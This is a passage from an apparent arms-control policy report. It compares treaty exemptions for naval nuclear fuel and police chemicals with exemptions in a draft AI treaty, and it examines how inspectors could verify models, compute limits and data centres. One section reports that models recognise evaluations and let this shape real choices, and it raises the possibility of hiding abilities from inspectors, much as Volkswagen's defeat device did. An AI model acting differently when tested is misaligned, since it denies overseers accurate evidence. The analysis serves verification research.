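3. It keeps the IAEA informed of the total quantity and composition of the material outside safeguards.

The IAEA's consent covers only timing, reporting and procedure. Under the same paragraph, it may not involve "any approval or classified knowledge of the military activity". The agency can therefore ask how much uranium a navy has but has no right to judge whether the navy needs that much.

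No state has yet used this exemption. Canada planned nuclear submarines in the 1980s but dropped the idea. Australia announced in 2021 that it would acquire eight with American and British help under the AUKUS pact. The IAEA (2023) has confirmed that Article 14 of Australia's safeguards agreement, which follows the agency's model agreement, allows the use of nuclear material for submarine propulsion once Australia and the agency have made an arrangement. Brazil has been developing its own nuclear submarine for decades. South Korea joined Australia and Brazil in late 2025, when the United States approved its submarine plan.

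| | Australia | Brazil | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel | Weapons-grade uranium | Low-enriched uranium | Supplier undecided |
| Source of the reactor | United States and Britain, as sealed units | Brazil's own industry | Details unsettled |
| Clause | Article 14, safeguards do not apply | Article 13, special procedures | Article 14 |
| Position in 2026 | Talks continuing | Talks continuing | Formal notice given, talks to continue in 2027 |

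Tariq Rauf, a former IAEA official, calls paragraph 14 a loophole in *Addressing the Challenges of Nuclear Submarine Proliferation* (2026). He expects the three programmes to put several thousand kilograms of enriched uranium outside the agency's accounting. Navies keep the amounts secret. If each Australian submarine carried 500 kg of uranium enriched to 93%, in line with outside estimates, it would hold nearly 19 significant quantities, and the fleet about 150. A submarine can be at sea for longer than the month the IAEA normally allows itself to detect a theft of such material.

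The design of Australia's submarines partly makes up for this. The reactors will arrive as complete welded units and run for the submarine's whole life without refuelling. To get at the uranium, Australia would have to cut a reactor open and then separate the uranium from the rest of the fuel, and it has promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess fuel. Rauf asks whether a later government could reverse those promises. Brazil's fuel, by contrast, would need further enrichment before it could be used in a bomb, but Brazil has its own enrichment plants and has not accepted an Additional Protocol.

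In June, Australia and the IAEA were still negotiating how to draw the material balance area and how to inspect the new sites, according to *Agenda item 11* (2026), a statement to the IAEA's Board of Governors by the Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna. Inspectors had already made short-notice visits and taken environmental samples. The Mission had told the Board at an earlier meeting that the partners' own agreement forbids them to send nuclear material until the arrangement is in place. That rule is a useful safeguard because it gives Australia a reason to finish the talks before the fuel arrives.

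Brazil has been negotiating with the IAEA since 2022. Its safeguards agreement, which also includes Argentina and the two countries' joint inspection agency, provides for "special procedures" where the IAEA's model agreement provides for not applying safeguards. According to the IAEA's *Naval nuclear propulsion* (2024), inspectors visited the plants, proposed ways to keep the fuel's design secret, and in September 2024 tested a method for checking the land-based prototype reactor during construction. The talks had accelerated by late 2025, according to the Permanent Mission of Japan in Vienna's *Statement by Minister SHIMIZU Chitaru at the IAEA Board of Governors Meeting* (2025). Brazil (2026) told the NPT review conference in May that its programme poses no proliferation risk, and it was still developing the procedures.

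South Korea had formally notified the IAEA by September that it intended to consult on a safeguards arrangement, according to The Korea Times' *IAEA says Korea notifies intent to consult on safeguards arrangement* (2026). In its first report on the programme, in November, the IAEA said it was satisfied with Seoul's cooperation, according to the South Korean news site Pressian (2026).

Most of the public argument is about who should approve the arrangements. China wants all member states to decide how the IAEA monitors the fuel. It repeated this demand over South Korea's submarines on 18 November, and Washington replied that the IAEA already has the authority to negotiate (Alaska Native News, *US backs IAEA authority to negotiate South Korean submarine safeguards*, 2026). The AUKUS partners say that Australia's finished arrangement will go to the Board "for appropriate action". *UK Right of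 Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners IAEA September 2026* (2026), from Britain's foreign ministry, the FCDO, calls suggestions that they would bypass the Board false. But "appropriate action" leaves open whether the Board would have to approve the arrangement or merely take note of it. Rauf also doubts that, after more than four years, the Board knows much about the reactors or their fuel.

Negotiators wrote paragraph 14 in a few months and left the hard questions unresolved until a state wanted to use it. More than fifty years later, inspectors must answer those questions while dealing with governments that have already committed to buying or building submarines.

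### Chemicals that police may use

The Chemical Weapons Convention lists "law enforcement including domestic riot control purposes" as a permitted purpose. Without that phrase, police could not use tear gas. A separate clause forbids using riot control agents as a method of warfare. The Convention defines these agents as chemicals not listed in its schedules that quickly cause irritation or disabling effects that disappear soon after exposure ends.

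The Chemical Weapons Convention permits the use of toxic chemicals for "law enforcement including domestic riot control purposes." The word "including" presumably means that law enforcement covers other uses too, and scholars often cite executions by lethal injection as an example. Some governments argued that police could therefore use stronger chemicals than tear gas. Others replied that this would let any state develop new incapacitating weapons and call them police equipment.

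On 23 October 2002, about 40 Chechen militants took more than 800 people hostage in a Moscow theatre. Three days later, Russian forces pumped an anaesthetic aerosol through the ventilation and stormed the building. About 130 hostages died, nearly all from the chemical or poor medical care afterwards. Russia's health minister said the chemical was a derivative of fentanyl, a powerful opioid. Years later, British government scientists found traces of two such drugs on survivors' clothing: carfentanil, which vets use on large animals, and remifentanil, which surgeons use on people.

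These drugs do not fit the definition of a riot control agent, because they can kill long after exposure ends. Russia's action was lawful only if "law enforcement" covers more than riot control. No other party formally challenged Russia under the Convention. Many governments sympathised with a state facing armed hostage-takers, and some may have wanted to keep the option of using such drugs themselves.

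The parties took 19 years to answer the question the siege had raised. On 1 December 2021 their annual conference decided, by 85 votes to 10 with 33 abstentions, that spraying chemicals that act on the central nervous system is inconsistent with law enforcement. Russia voted against. The decision covers only aerosols, so states may still study these drugs and use them in other ways. Its strength is that it depends on an act a witness can see. Investigators can establish that officers pumped an opioid into a building without knowing what their commander intended.

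The dispute in Ukraine concerns CS, a tear gas that every police force may have. In 2024, two laboratories testing for the OPCW found CS in a grenade shell and soil that Ukraine had collected after an incident in the Dnipropetrovsk region. The OPCW's findings identify the chemical but do not establish who used it. Riot police could lawfully have used the same grenade, but its use on a battlefield is a prohibited method of warfare, because armies use irritants to make other weapons more effective. Dutch intelligence described Russian drones dropping gas grenades into trenches to drive soldiers out, so that other drones or artillery could hit them. IDSA's *Chemical and Biological News* (2025), a digest from an Indian defence institute, collects these reports.

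Dutch and German agencies also reported that Russian troops were using chloropicrin, which can kill in enclosed spaces. Chloropicrin is on Schedule 3, so no state can claim it as a riot control agent. Russia called the accusations baseless. In July 2025 Ukraine asked the OPCW's governing body to open an investigation.

Routine verification could not have prevented any of this. States must declare which riot control agents they hold, but not how much, so inspectors have no declared quantity to compare with what a police force might need. Yet under the Convention's general test, "types and quantities" must fit the declared purpose.

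### What the disputes have in common

In each case the exemption covers something identical or close to the banned item, and only the stated use differs. India could have put a device like its 1974 one in a weapon. Police can use the same tear gas grenade that an army could use in battle. Naval fuel is a partial exception, because a state would have to remove it from the reactor and process it before using it in a weapon, which gives inspectors something to watch for.

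Chemical inspectors can check a plant's claim that it uses phosgene to make plastic by comparing the amounts of each, because the factory has a product and customers. Other exemptions are harder to check. Nobody can calculate how large a nuclear explosion India needed for research on excavation, navies keep the fuel loads of their reactors secret, and no agency collects figures on tear gas.

The government also makes the claim itself, usually through its armed forces, police or nuclear scientists. A government has some reason to find out and report when a private company breaks the rules on scheduled chemicals, but it is unlikely to report its own navy.

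How quickly states dealt with each exemption depended mostly on how many of them still wanted it. They almost completely closed the exemption for peaceful nuclear explosions once the explosions proved useless. They narrowed the law enforcement exemption only for a method that few police forces used. The naval exemption has not changed, and more states are now asking to use it. AI exemptions would probably be more like the naval one, since companies and armies would build systems and jobs around them. Negotiators would therefore have to get most of the limits right at the start.

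### Safety evaluations

Safety evaluations, the first item in the MIRI draft's exemption clause, are the exemption most like a peaceful nuclear explosion, though they sound like the least worrying.

Most safety evaluations don't need a large training run. Researchers question an existing model, or train it a little further to see whether it has hidden abilities. The draft allows up to 10^23 FLOP of further training for each run, which should be enough for most such work. An evaluation would need an exemption mainly if it were meant to study what happens above the limit, such as whether a new training method produces a dangerous model at 10^25 FLOP. The only sure way to find out is to train the model, so the exemption could allow a laboratory to make a dangerous one.

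A developer with an ordinary language model would also have a reason to mislabel a run as an evaluation, because an exempted activity between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP can get a presumption of approval.

Article V of the NPT suggests a better arrangement: giving states the benefit without the device. Parties could propose an evaluation, and the technical body would carry it out at a site that American and Chinese staff run together. The parties would receive the results, but the model would stay on the site, and staff would delete it by a fixed date unless both governments agreed to keep it. A clause might read: "Evaluation may include further training of a lawfully held model within the ordinary limits. Any evaluation that exceeds those limits shall take place only at the technical body's facility."

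The 1976 treaty suggests a second limit. It gave peaceful explosions the same ceiling as weapons tests, which removed the incentive to relabel the tests. An AI agreement can't quite do that, since the exemption exists to exceed the ordinary limit, but it could set an absolute ceiling for every exempted run. If that ceiling were 10^25 FLOP, for example, a developer who obtained an exemption dishonestly could exceed the ordinary limit by at most a factor of ten. The present text sets no ceiling for exempted runs.

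### Activities "deemed safe"

After naming driving and medicine, the draft's exemption clause adds "other activities deemed safe by the Director-General". Like the word "including" in the Chemical Weapons Convention, this extends a short list to anything that somebody can argue belongs on it. The draft does better in one respect, because an international official decides what is exempt and either the United States or China can object, whereas Russia decided for itself that its gas was a law enforcement chemical.

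Even so, the text gives the Director-General no standard for "safe". It also refers to activities, which could mean a whole class of systems, such as customer service assistants. Some of these would be narrow, and others could be general models labelled as customer service assistants.

A mistaken exemption would be hard to withdraw. Under Article III of the draft, each member of the Executive Council has a veto over the technical body's decisions, which Scher and colleagues present as a check on that body, and the Council's own initiatives need consensus. Suppose the Director-General exempts a class of models that American companies sell, and China later decides that the class has become dangerous. The United States could veto a withdrawal by the Director-General, and it could withhold consensus if China proposed one in the Council. China could be sure of blocking the exemption only before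 it began, when the least was known about it.

The simplest remedy is an expiry date, which the draft already sets for emergency changes to its thresholds. If every exemption lapsed after a year, its supporters would need to renew it, and a veto would restore the ban instead of preserving the exemption, as it does when exemptions are open-ended. Developers would dislike the uncertainty, and a hospital would need some assurance that it could keep using a model it had already bought. The one-year limit could therefore apply only to new training, with a longer period for systems in use.

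Negotiators could also require each exemption to name a system and give reasons for believing it safe that others can check: the data it was trained on, what it can operate, and which tests it must fail. A cancer detector, for instance, should be unable to write working software. The 2021 decision helped because "aerosolised", unlike "safe", describes something observable. A published list of exemptions would also let governments outside the Council see how the category was growing, much as regular reports on naval reactors let the IAEA's Board follow those programmes.

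### Sensitive data centres

Article VII.5 is the provision that looks most like paragraph 14. Under it, the technical body would use different methods for different chip clusters, depending on how likely they are to run AI and how sensitive they are for national security. Sensitive sites might get more automated monitoring and "less extensive physical access for foreign inspectors". Scher and colleagues explain that armies and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring, even of data centres unrelated to AI, and that the provision would make the agreement easier for them to accept. They add that the parties would still have to verify that nobody uses these sites for dangerous work, and that other states might think the arrangement unfair.

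This is stricter than the naval exemption because verification never stops. But the two criteria can conflict. A military cluster that runs AI models all day is both highly sensitive and highly likely to be used for AI, and the text does not specify which criterion takes priority. It also does not specify who decides whether a site is sensitive. If governments could decide for themselves, a government could avoid inspectors by moving a project into an army building.

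The substitute methods are also weak. Scher and colleagues think owners could probably bypass today's remote monitoring, so inspectors would need to be on site until better technology arrives. So at sensitive sites, the draft would rely most on the methods its drafters trust least. Article VII requires owners to switch off their chips when monitoring gives too little assurance, with no exception for military sites. But the technical body would make that decision, so the United States or China could veto it for its own data centre.

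Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, American and Soviet monitors checked a former missile plant without entering it. They could stay outside around the clock, weigh the larger vehicles that left and X-ray some of them. This worked because a missile is large and has to leave through a gate. Monitors at a data centre's perimeter could count chips going in and out, but they could not stop a trained model from leaving, because it does not have to pass through a gate.

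A sensitive site could, however, accept physical limits in exchange for privacy. Most military and intelligence work with AI presumably involves running existing models, so the owner could wire the chips in the small, slowly linked groups proposed for ordinary data centres. Each group would need about three months to reach 10^24 FLOP. Foreign inspectors could check the cables every month with the screens covered, so they would never see what the chips were computing, and cameras could monitor the cabling in between. A group could complete at most about a third of a prohibited run between visits.

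Negotiators would also need to limit how much an exemption can cover. Paragraph 14 requires a state to report how much material it has taken out of safeguards but sets no maximum, so it doesn't limit how many submarines a state can fuel. An AI agreement could require each party to list its sensitive clusters and could cap their combined capacity, with any excess subject to ordinary inspection. It could also bar a government from designating a cluster as sensitive after the technical body has asked to inspect it, and prevent either Council member from vetoing an order to switch off chips on its own territory. Armies would probably resist that last rule most, but without it the strongest safeguard in Article VII would not bind the two states that own most of the chips.

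## Why an AI system is harder to hold to a declared purpose

In the disputes over peaceful explosions, submarine fuel and tear gas, governments disagreed about what an object was for, but they could usually agree on what it was. Laboratories identified the CS in the Ukrainian grenade shell, and submarine fuel is uranium however a navy uses it. Inspectors of an exempted AI system would mostly examine a trained model, which is a file of billions of numbers, and nobody can tell what a model can do just by reading those numbers.

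| | Toxic chemical | Uranium | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| How inspectors identify it | Match with a reference sample | Measure the isotopes | Set it tasks, which may miss abilities |
| Turning the permitted form into the prohibited one | Reactions in a chemical plant | Enrichment or reprocessing plant | More training, sometimes under an hour |
| What a thief leaves behind | A smaller stock | A smaller stock | The same file |
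| Effect of being tested | None | None | It may recognise the test |
| Amount needed for harm | Fixed | Roughly fixed | Compute needed falls every year |

### Identifying a model

A chemist identifies sarin by comparing a sample with a known reference, and laboratories in different countries should get the same result. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) argue that arms control verification relies on physical measurements that experts can check against an objective standard. Their example is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25. The two looked the same from outside, but the SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 carried one, so inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons they gave off.

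No comparable instrument measures how narrow a model is. Developers test a model by giving it tasks, which can prove that it has an ability but not that it lacks one. If an inspector gets a supposed cancer detector to write working software, the detector is not narrow. If 1,000 randomly chosen attempts all fail, the inspector can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of similar attempts would succeed. But someone trying to misuse the model would look for unusual ways of asking, which the random attempts may not have included.

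In *The GPT Dilemma*, Hickey (2024) writes that evaluators often cannot check whether a model saw the test questions during training. Hickey also notes that GPT-4 could navigate a map and draw a picture in code, although nobody had trained it to do either. Some researchers try to infer a model's abilities from its internal workings instead. Fujimoto and Benz think these methods are not yet good enough to produce evidence that all experts would accept.

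However, inspectors can sometimes see from a system's design that it is narrow. Suppose a driving system takes in camera images and can output only steering, braking and acceleration. It cannot write software because it has no way to output text, and its owner would have to rebuild and retrain it to change that. Checking a system's outputs in this way is about as close to a laboratory test as AI inspectors can get, but it works only when the set of outputs is small and fixed. Some developers have begun to build driving systems on general models. In 2024 researchers at Waymo, which runs robotaxis, described one that used Google's Gemini. An inspector could learn much less from the design of such a system.

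### Converting it

A state that wants to make a bomb from reactor fuel needs a plant that inspectors can look for. If it starts from fresh fuel, it has to enrich the uranium further in a centrifuge plant. If it starts from used fuel, it needs a heavily shielded plant to extract the plutonium, which gives off krypton gas that monitors can sometimes detect from a distance.

A developer converts a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. Hickey points out that this takes far less data than the original training, so a model's abilities can change at low cost. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model with 70 billion parameters on 100 million tokens (word fragments), or about 75 million words. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token, which gives about 4 × 10^19 FLOP. Sixteen H100 chips, roughly the largest cluster that the MIRI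 draft leaves unregistered, would finish in about 45 minutes and use less than a thousandth of the draft's 10^23 FLOP limit on post-training.

Sometimes conversion doesn't require training. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products that are "the same underlying model". Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations working in those fields can apply for Mythos. Anyone who removed Fable's safeguards would presumably have something close to Mythos.

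Chemical weapons negotiators have already had to deal with a weapon that could be made in seconds. American engineers designed an artillery shell in which two less poisonous chemicals mixed in flight to form sarin. One was mostly rubbing alcohol, which no treaty could control. Negotiators put the other, known as DF, on Schedule 1 with sarin. An AI agreement could similarly apply its strict rules to any model that a short training run could make dangerous, whatever its owner currently uses it for. Those rules would be hard to apply to the many capable models that people have already downloaded.

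Inspectors could also measure how easily a model can be converted to a forbidden use. They would take a copy of the medical company's model, train it on programming with a fixed budget, and then test how well it writes software. If 10^20 FLOP were enough to make it a good programmer, the agreement would treat it as the IAEA treats plutonium metal, which a state could make into bomb parts within days. If it still programmed badly after 10^23 FLOP, inspectors could treat it more like low-enriched uranium and visit less often. The result would depend on the testers' skill, since a violator might know a better way to train the model. But it would be a better measure of the danger than a list of questions the model failed to answer, because short training mostly brings out or extends what a model has already learned.

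### Copying it

Nuclear accounting can detect theft because stolen plutonium is missing from the inventory. When someone steals a model by copying it, the owner still has the original, so an inventory would not reveal the theft. Hickey notes that model weights are relatively small files, which makes them easy to move without detection. At two bytes per parameter, the 70-billion-parameter model would take up 140 gigabytes. It would fit on a portable drive, and an office connection of one gigabit per second could send it in about 19 minutes.

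Inspectors could respond by measuring what leaves the building. The hospital network from an earlier example reads two million scans a year. If each written report takes up 5 kilobytes, the network sends out about 10 gigabytes a year. Even if a thief replaced every report with a piece of the model, copying the whole model would take 14 years. Inspectors could therefore limit outgoing data to a little more than the reports require, and seal the machines so that nobody could carry a drive out. The limit would need some slack to keep the doctors' software working well, but even with a tenfold allowance the thief would need more than a year.

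Limiting outgoing data works for a model that stays in one place and sends out only short answers. But a carmaker has to put a copy of its driving model in every car it sells, and a limit on data can't recover those copies. The agreement would have to rely on the model being narrow enough that a stolen copy would not matter.

### When the model recognises the test

Thiodiglycol behaves the same whether an inspector or a customer opens the drum, but many advanced AI models can tell when they are being tested. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 and found that in 96% of cases it considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that let overseers catch misbehaving AI systems are weakening.

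The 96% figure is not the share of cases in which the model behaved differently. Anthropic's own audits come closer to measuring that share. A separate AI investigator examined the model's internal workings for signs that it treated a situation as a test and let this influence a real choice. It found them in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for the older Opus 5. These figures come from Anthropic's report on the model. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post that discusses them, mainly criticises the company for barely estimating how much awareness of being tested changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

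An inspector testing an exempted system would worry mainly that it might hide an ability, perhaps because its developer had trained it to. Volkswagen similarly equipped its diesel cars with software that detected the official emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on only during the test. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the higher emissions in 2014 by measuring cars on the road.

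Re-running a random selection of the hospital's scans would test its model in ordinary use, much as a road test does for a car. But it would reveal little about forbidden abilities, because a request to write software would stand out among chest X-rays and the model could recognise it as a test. To look for those abilities, inspectors would do better to train a copy of the model on programming. A model can deliberately fail a question, but avoiding learning from thousands of worked examples would probably be harder.

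An AI system needs some general knowledge to recognise that it is being tested. A network trained only to sort X-rays has no information about inspectors, so if a supposedly narrow system recognised inspections, that alone would be good evidence that it was not narrow. The problem of systems recognising tests is therefore worst for diagnostic assistants and other products that developers build from general language models.

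### What happens to a fixed limit in three years

The lethal dose of VX is the same now as in 1960, but the compute needed to train a model of a given ability falls every year as developers find better methods and data. A limit of 10^24 FLOP therefore allows more capable models each year, even if the limit itself doesn't change.

*The Closing Window* (August 2026), the most recent survey of the evidence, reports that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. The lower end matches Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which put the halving time at about eight months, or a factor of roughly 2.8 a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also estimated a factor of about 3, based on falling prices after removing the effects of competition and cheaper hardware. The upper end comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic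 Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which tracked the least compute anyone had used to reach each of several scores on an index of model ability.

Other estimates fall both inside and outside this range. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found rates from 2 to 400, with a median of about 10, but calls its method quite unreliable. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* gives the lowest figure, 1.6, with training data and model size held fixed.

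The table shows how four of these rates would affect the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP if they continued for three years. The last column uses the largest cluster that can stay unregistered.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | A run of 10^24 FLOP would match a present-day run of | Limit that would keep today's protection | Time for 16 H100s to reach that limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times (Gundlach) | 4 × 10^24 | 2.4 × 10^23 | 178 days |
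| 3 times (*The Closing Window*, low) | 2.7 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 27 days |
| 10 times (*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, median) | 10^27 | 10^21 | 17.5 hours |
| 60 times (*The Closing Window*, high) | 2 × 10^29 | 4.6 × 10^18 | 5 minutes |

If training becomes ten times more efficient each year, a developer who obeys the MIRI limit three years from now could train a model that Aguirre's much higher cap would only just allow today. The rate in the last row probably couldn't last for three years, because it implies that 16 chips could then do in five minutes what now takes them about two years.

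The estimates differ partly because Gundlach's figure counts only better algorithms, while the MIRI figure compares real models, whose developers also had better data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of the improvement might come from data. The MIRI figure seems more relevant to a treaty, since a violator would use good data too. To be enough, a restriction on algorithm research would therefore also have to cover work on training data.

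Negotiators can lower the limit as methods improve, and *The Closing Window* regards this as necessary. But a lower limit covers more ordinary work. If methods improve tenfold each year, the limit would have to fall after three years to 10^21 FLOP, a tenth of the amount the draft now lets anyone use without a report. A lower limit would also push prohibited training onto clusters too small to find. *The Closing Window* concludes that controls on compute would probably become unworkable if, for example, a single consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

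More hopefully, a cap on compute might itself slow the erosion. Nearly all the estimates cover years when developers' compute budgets were growing about fourfold annually. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that much of the measured progress may have come from this growth, because some improvements are worth more at larger scale. It attributes most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 to two such improvements, the switch to transformers (the type of network behind today's language models) and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. If budgets stopped growing, these gains would presumably stop growing too.

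Automation could speed up progress in algorithms. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that this progress comes mostly from standard research and engineering, which AI systems may take over relatively early. Negotiators would be unwise to assume that the compute needed to reach a given capability will fall by less than a factor of three each year.

The nuclear regime has already been through a large gain in efficiency. The first American gaseous diffusion plants used roughly 50 times as much electricity as modern centrifuges to do the same enrichment work, so hidden diffusion plants were much easier to find. The regime survived the switch to centrifuges, but the switch took about three decades. If AI training became three times more efficient each year, it would make a 50-fold gain in about three and a half years.

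### Whether dual use is new

Chemical equipment, like AI, can serve both peaceful and harmful purposes. Chemical companies make medicines in reaction vessels, and they could use many of the same vessels to make poisons. Critics of the comparison with arms control often say that AI is harder to control because it has both kinds of use. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, contrasts sarin, which has no civilian use, with a cluster of chips, which can train both medical models and cyberweapons. But sarin is a finished weapon and the cluster is equipment, so the cluster's chemical counterpart is the reaction vessel.

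Uranium enrichment is hard to hold to a declared purpose. Enriching uranium to 5% uranium-235 for a power station takes about four-fifths of the work needed to make it weapons-grade. A plant that keeps one large reactor supplied could in principle turn a stock of this fuel into one significant quantity of weapons-grade uranium in about four days, once its operators had rearranged the pipes between the centrifuges. Inspectors have managed this risk for decades, partly because the two products are physically different, so swipe samples can expose a plant that has made weapons-grade uranium.

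Phosgene is the same molecule in a plastics factory as in a chemical shell. The Chemical Weapons Convention handles it with light checks on quantities, and states accept the remaining risk because armies have much more effective poisons. The MIRI draft takes the same approach to general-purpose models trained with less than 10^24 FLOP. An exempted model above that limit would be more worrying, because it might be as dangerous as a Schedule 1 chemical and would be as hard to tell from a peaceful model as weapons phosgene is from industrial phosgene.

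Multipurpose chemical plants are probably the closest parallel to large data centres. OPCW inspectors visit about 3% of these plants a year and know little about their equipment beforehand. Dual use is an old problem, and chemical and nuclear arms control have not solved it everywhere.

Hickey offers a more precise version of the objection, borrowed from the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. They ask how easily a rival can tell military from civilian uses of a technology, and how deeply each sector has built it into its work. A technology is hardest to monitor when the uses look alike and both sectors depend on it, because inspectors then have to see a great deal, including things an army would rather hide. General-purpose AI has both features. Military and civilian uses of space technology and computer hacking tools are also hard to tell apart, and states have few agreements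 that include inspections of either.

People who reject arms control as a tool for governing AI face the same problem of verifying purpose. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers from Perry World House, a policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania, describes traditional arms control as ill-suited to artificial general intelligence. One alternative it discusses is an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian applications. The cartel would still need a way to tell military applications from civilian ones.

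### Checking the chips instead

Many of these difficulties disappear if inspectors examine hardware instead of models, because a chip cannot recognise that it is being tested and a stolen chip is physically missing. Baker (2023) argues for this approach in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, which reviews how states verified three types of nuclear agreement: non-proliferation treaties, limits on American and Soviet arsenals, and bans on nuclear tests. For each type, the strongest verification system in wide use had no known major failures, although weaker earlier versions had some.

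The IAEA concentrates on nuclear material because getting hold of it is the hardest step in making a bomb. Uranium and plutonium are also fairly rare and give off radiation, which makes them unusually easy to track. Industrial-scale AI training needs thousands of specialised chips, which Baker proposes to verify through mechanisms built into the chips themselves. Baker argues that, with enough preparation, the main difficulties would be no worse than those that states have already managed in nuclear arms control. Governments would need to find ways to inspect chips without exposing their owners' data, and to set up a limited system early, with legal powers that they could extend quickly in a crisis. Baker roughly estimates that inspecting large AI data centres would cost no more than the nuclear inspections that states already accept.

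Baker's argument seems right for a general ban on large training runs, and the MIRI draft follows much the same plan. It works less well for exemptions, because it covers only training on a very large scale, and someone who holds an exempted model is already past the hardest step. An inspector counting chips by the thousand would never notice the 45 minutes of fine-tuning on 16 chips.

Chip records also show how much computing took place and, with the right equipment, which program ran, but not whether the resulting model is useful for anything besides medicine. One of Baker's examples is a rule that would halt training once a model's hacking ability reached a set level on an objective test. Devices on the chips could confirm that the developer ran the test, but somebody would still have to design a test that works. That test would again face the problems of identifying a model and of models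 that recognise evaluations.

Baker foresaw that fixed limits would erode, and suggested adjusting any threshold as algorithms become more efficient. But preparing chip inspections became more urgent after 2023. If the compute needed falls threefold each year, the number of chips a violator needs falls by two-thirds for every year spent developing those inspections.

### Making permitted systems look different

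Hickey suggests that if inspectors can't easily tell permitted systems from prohibited ones, states could agree to build permitted systems that are easy to recognise. Hickey is mainly concerned with military AI, and gives the example of the Aegis missile defence system. In 2009 Vladimir Putin welcomed an American plan to deploy it against Iranian missiles, because Moscow could see that it would be of little use against Russian ones.

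Hickey suggests highly specialised models as one way to get this effect, and says the narrow knowledge of self-driving systems already limits their misuse. But because developers keep making models more general, Hickey thinks limits on weapons such as missiles and drones are more practical than limits on models. Inspectors can see a missile launcher, but its owner can replace the software inside at any time. This may be good advice for military AI, but it does not help prevent superintelligence, which could be dangerous without being attached to any weapon.

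Specialised models suit exemptions much better than they suit arms control between armies, because the applicant has a reason to accept limits. Nuclear medicine offers a good precedent. Hospitals use technetium-99m for tens of millions of scans a year, and companies used to make its parent isotope by irradiating weapons-grade uranium. Governments paid for research on low-enriched replacements instead of relying on inspectors to guard that uranium indefinitely. By 2023 the main Western producers had switched, although the change created more radioactive waste. Doctors still get the isotope, and inspectors no longer have to decide whether a shipment of weapons-grade uranium is really for a hospital.

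An exemption could require an AI model to be trained from scratch on one kind of data and to give only a fixed set of answers, such as a probability for each of 200 diseases. Each kind of data could also have its own compute limit, such as a higher one for camera footage than for text. There is some precedent for this in a US executive order of October 2023, which set a reporting threshold of 10^23 operations, instead of 10^26, for models trained mainly on biological sequences because they might help somebody design a pathogen. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

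Hickey also describes a ratio that could help decide which systems qualify. It compares how much a model's military abilities improve with how much its civilian abilities improve, and a ratio near one means the two are hard to separate. Inspectors of exemptions could similarly compare improvement on unrelated tasks with improvement on the declared task. Suppose the carmaker trains its driving model at three sizes. If the larger versions have fewer accidents but none can write code, the ratio is close to zero and allowing more compute is fairly safe. If the medical company's larger models are 10% better at both diagnosis and programming, the ratio is one, and each increase in permitted compute improves the prohibited ability as much as the permitted one.

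How much usefulness is lost by using a specialised model depends on the task. A model that reads medical scans may lose little. A system that takes in doctors' notes and answers whatever a doctor asks is useful largely because it understands language in general. Low-enriched uranium can fuel a reactor but can't be used directly in a weapon, and nobody has yet found a similar way to keep a system's general understanding of language while removing its capacity for prohibited uses.

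## Who judges, and what follows a refusal

Under both the nuclear and the chemical treaties, governments, not inspectors, rule on whether a party broke the agreement, usually by vote, and decide what happens to the violator. Under an AI agreement modelled on them, an inspector who found that a supposed cancer detector writes good software could not rule that its owner had broken the agreement. North Korea and Iran have been the hardest tests of the nuclear procedure.

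### From finding to ruling

Under Article XII.C of the IAEA Statute, inspectors report non-compliance to the Director General, who must pass the report to the Board of Governors, made up of 35 member states. If the Board finds non-compliance, it calls on the state to correct it and reports the matter to the UN Security Council and General Assembly. The article *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* explains that the Board can take these steps one after another or all at once. Most Board decisions need a simple majority, and no state has a veto.

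Under the IAEA's model agreement of 1972, the Board may report a state if the agency cannot verify that nuclear material has stayed out of weapons. The Board does not have to prove that anybody is building a bomb, so a state cannot avoid being reported just by shutting inspectors out.

The Board's own penalties are mild. It can cut off technical help and ask for the return of material the agency supplied. It can also recommend suspending a state's membership privileges, but suspension takes a two-thirds vote of the General Conference, the yearly meeting of all member states. Only the Security Council can order every country to impose sanctions. Such an order needs nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto from the United States, Russia, China, Britain or France.

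The OPCW's Executive Council usually decides by consensus but can settle matters of substance by a two-thirds vote (OPCW, *Executive Council*). If a state ignores the Council's demands, the case can go to the annual conference of all parties, which can also decide by a two-thirds vote. The conference may suspend the state's rights, recommend sanctions or, in grave cases, bring the case to the United Nations.

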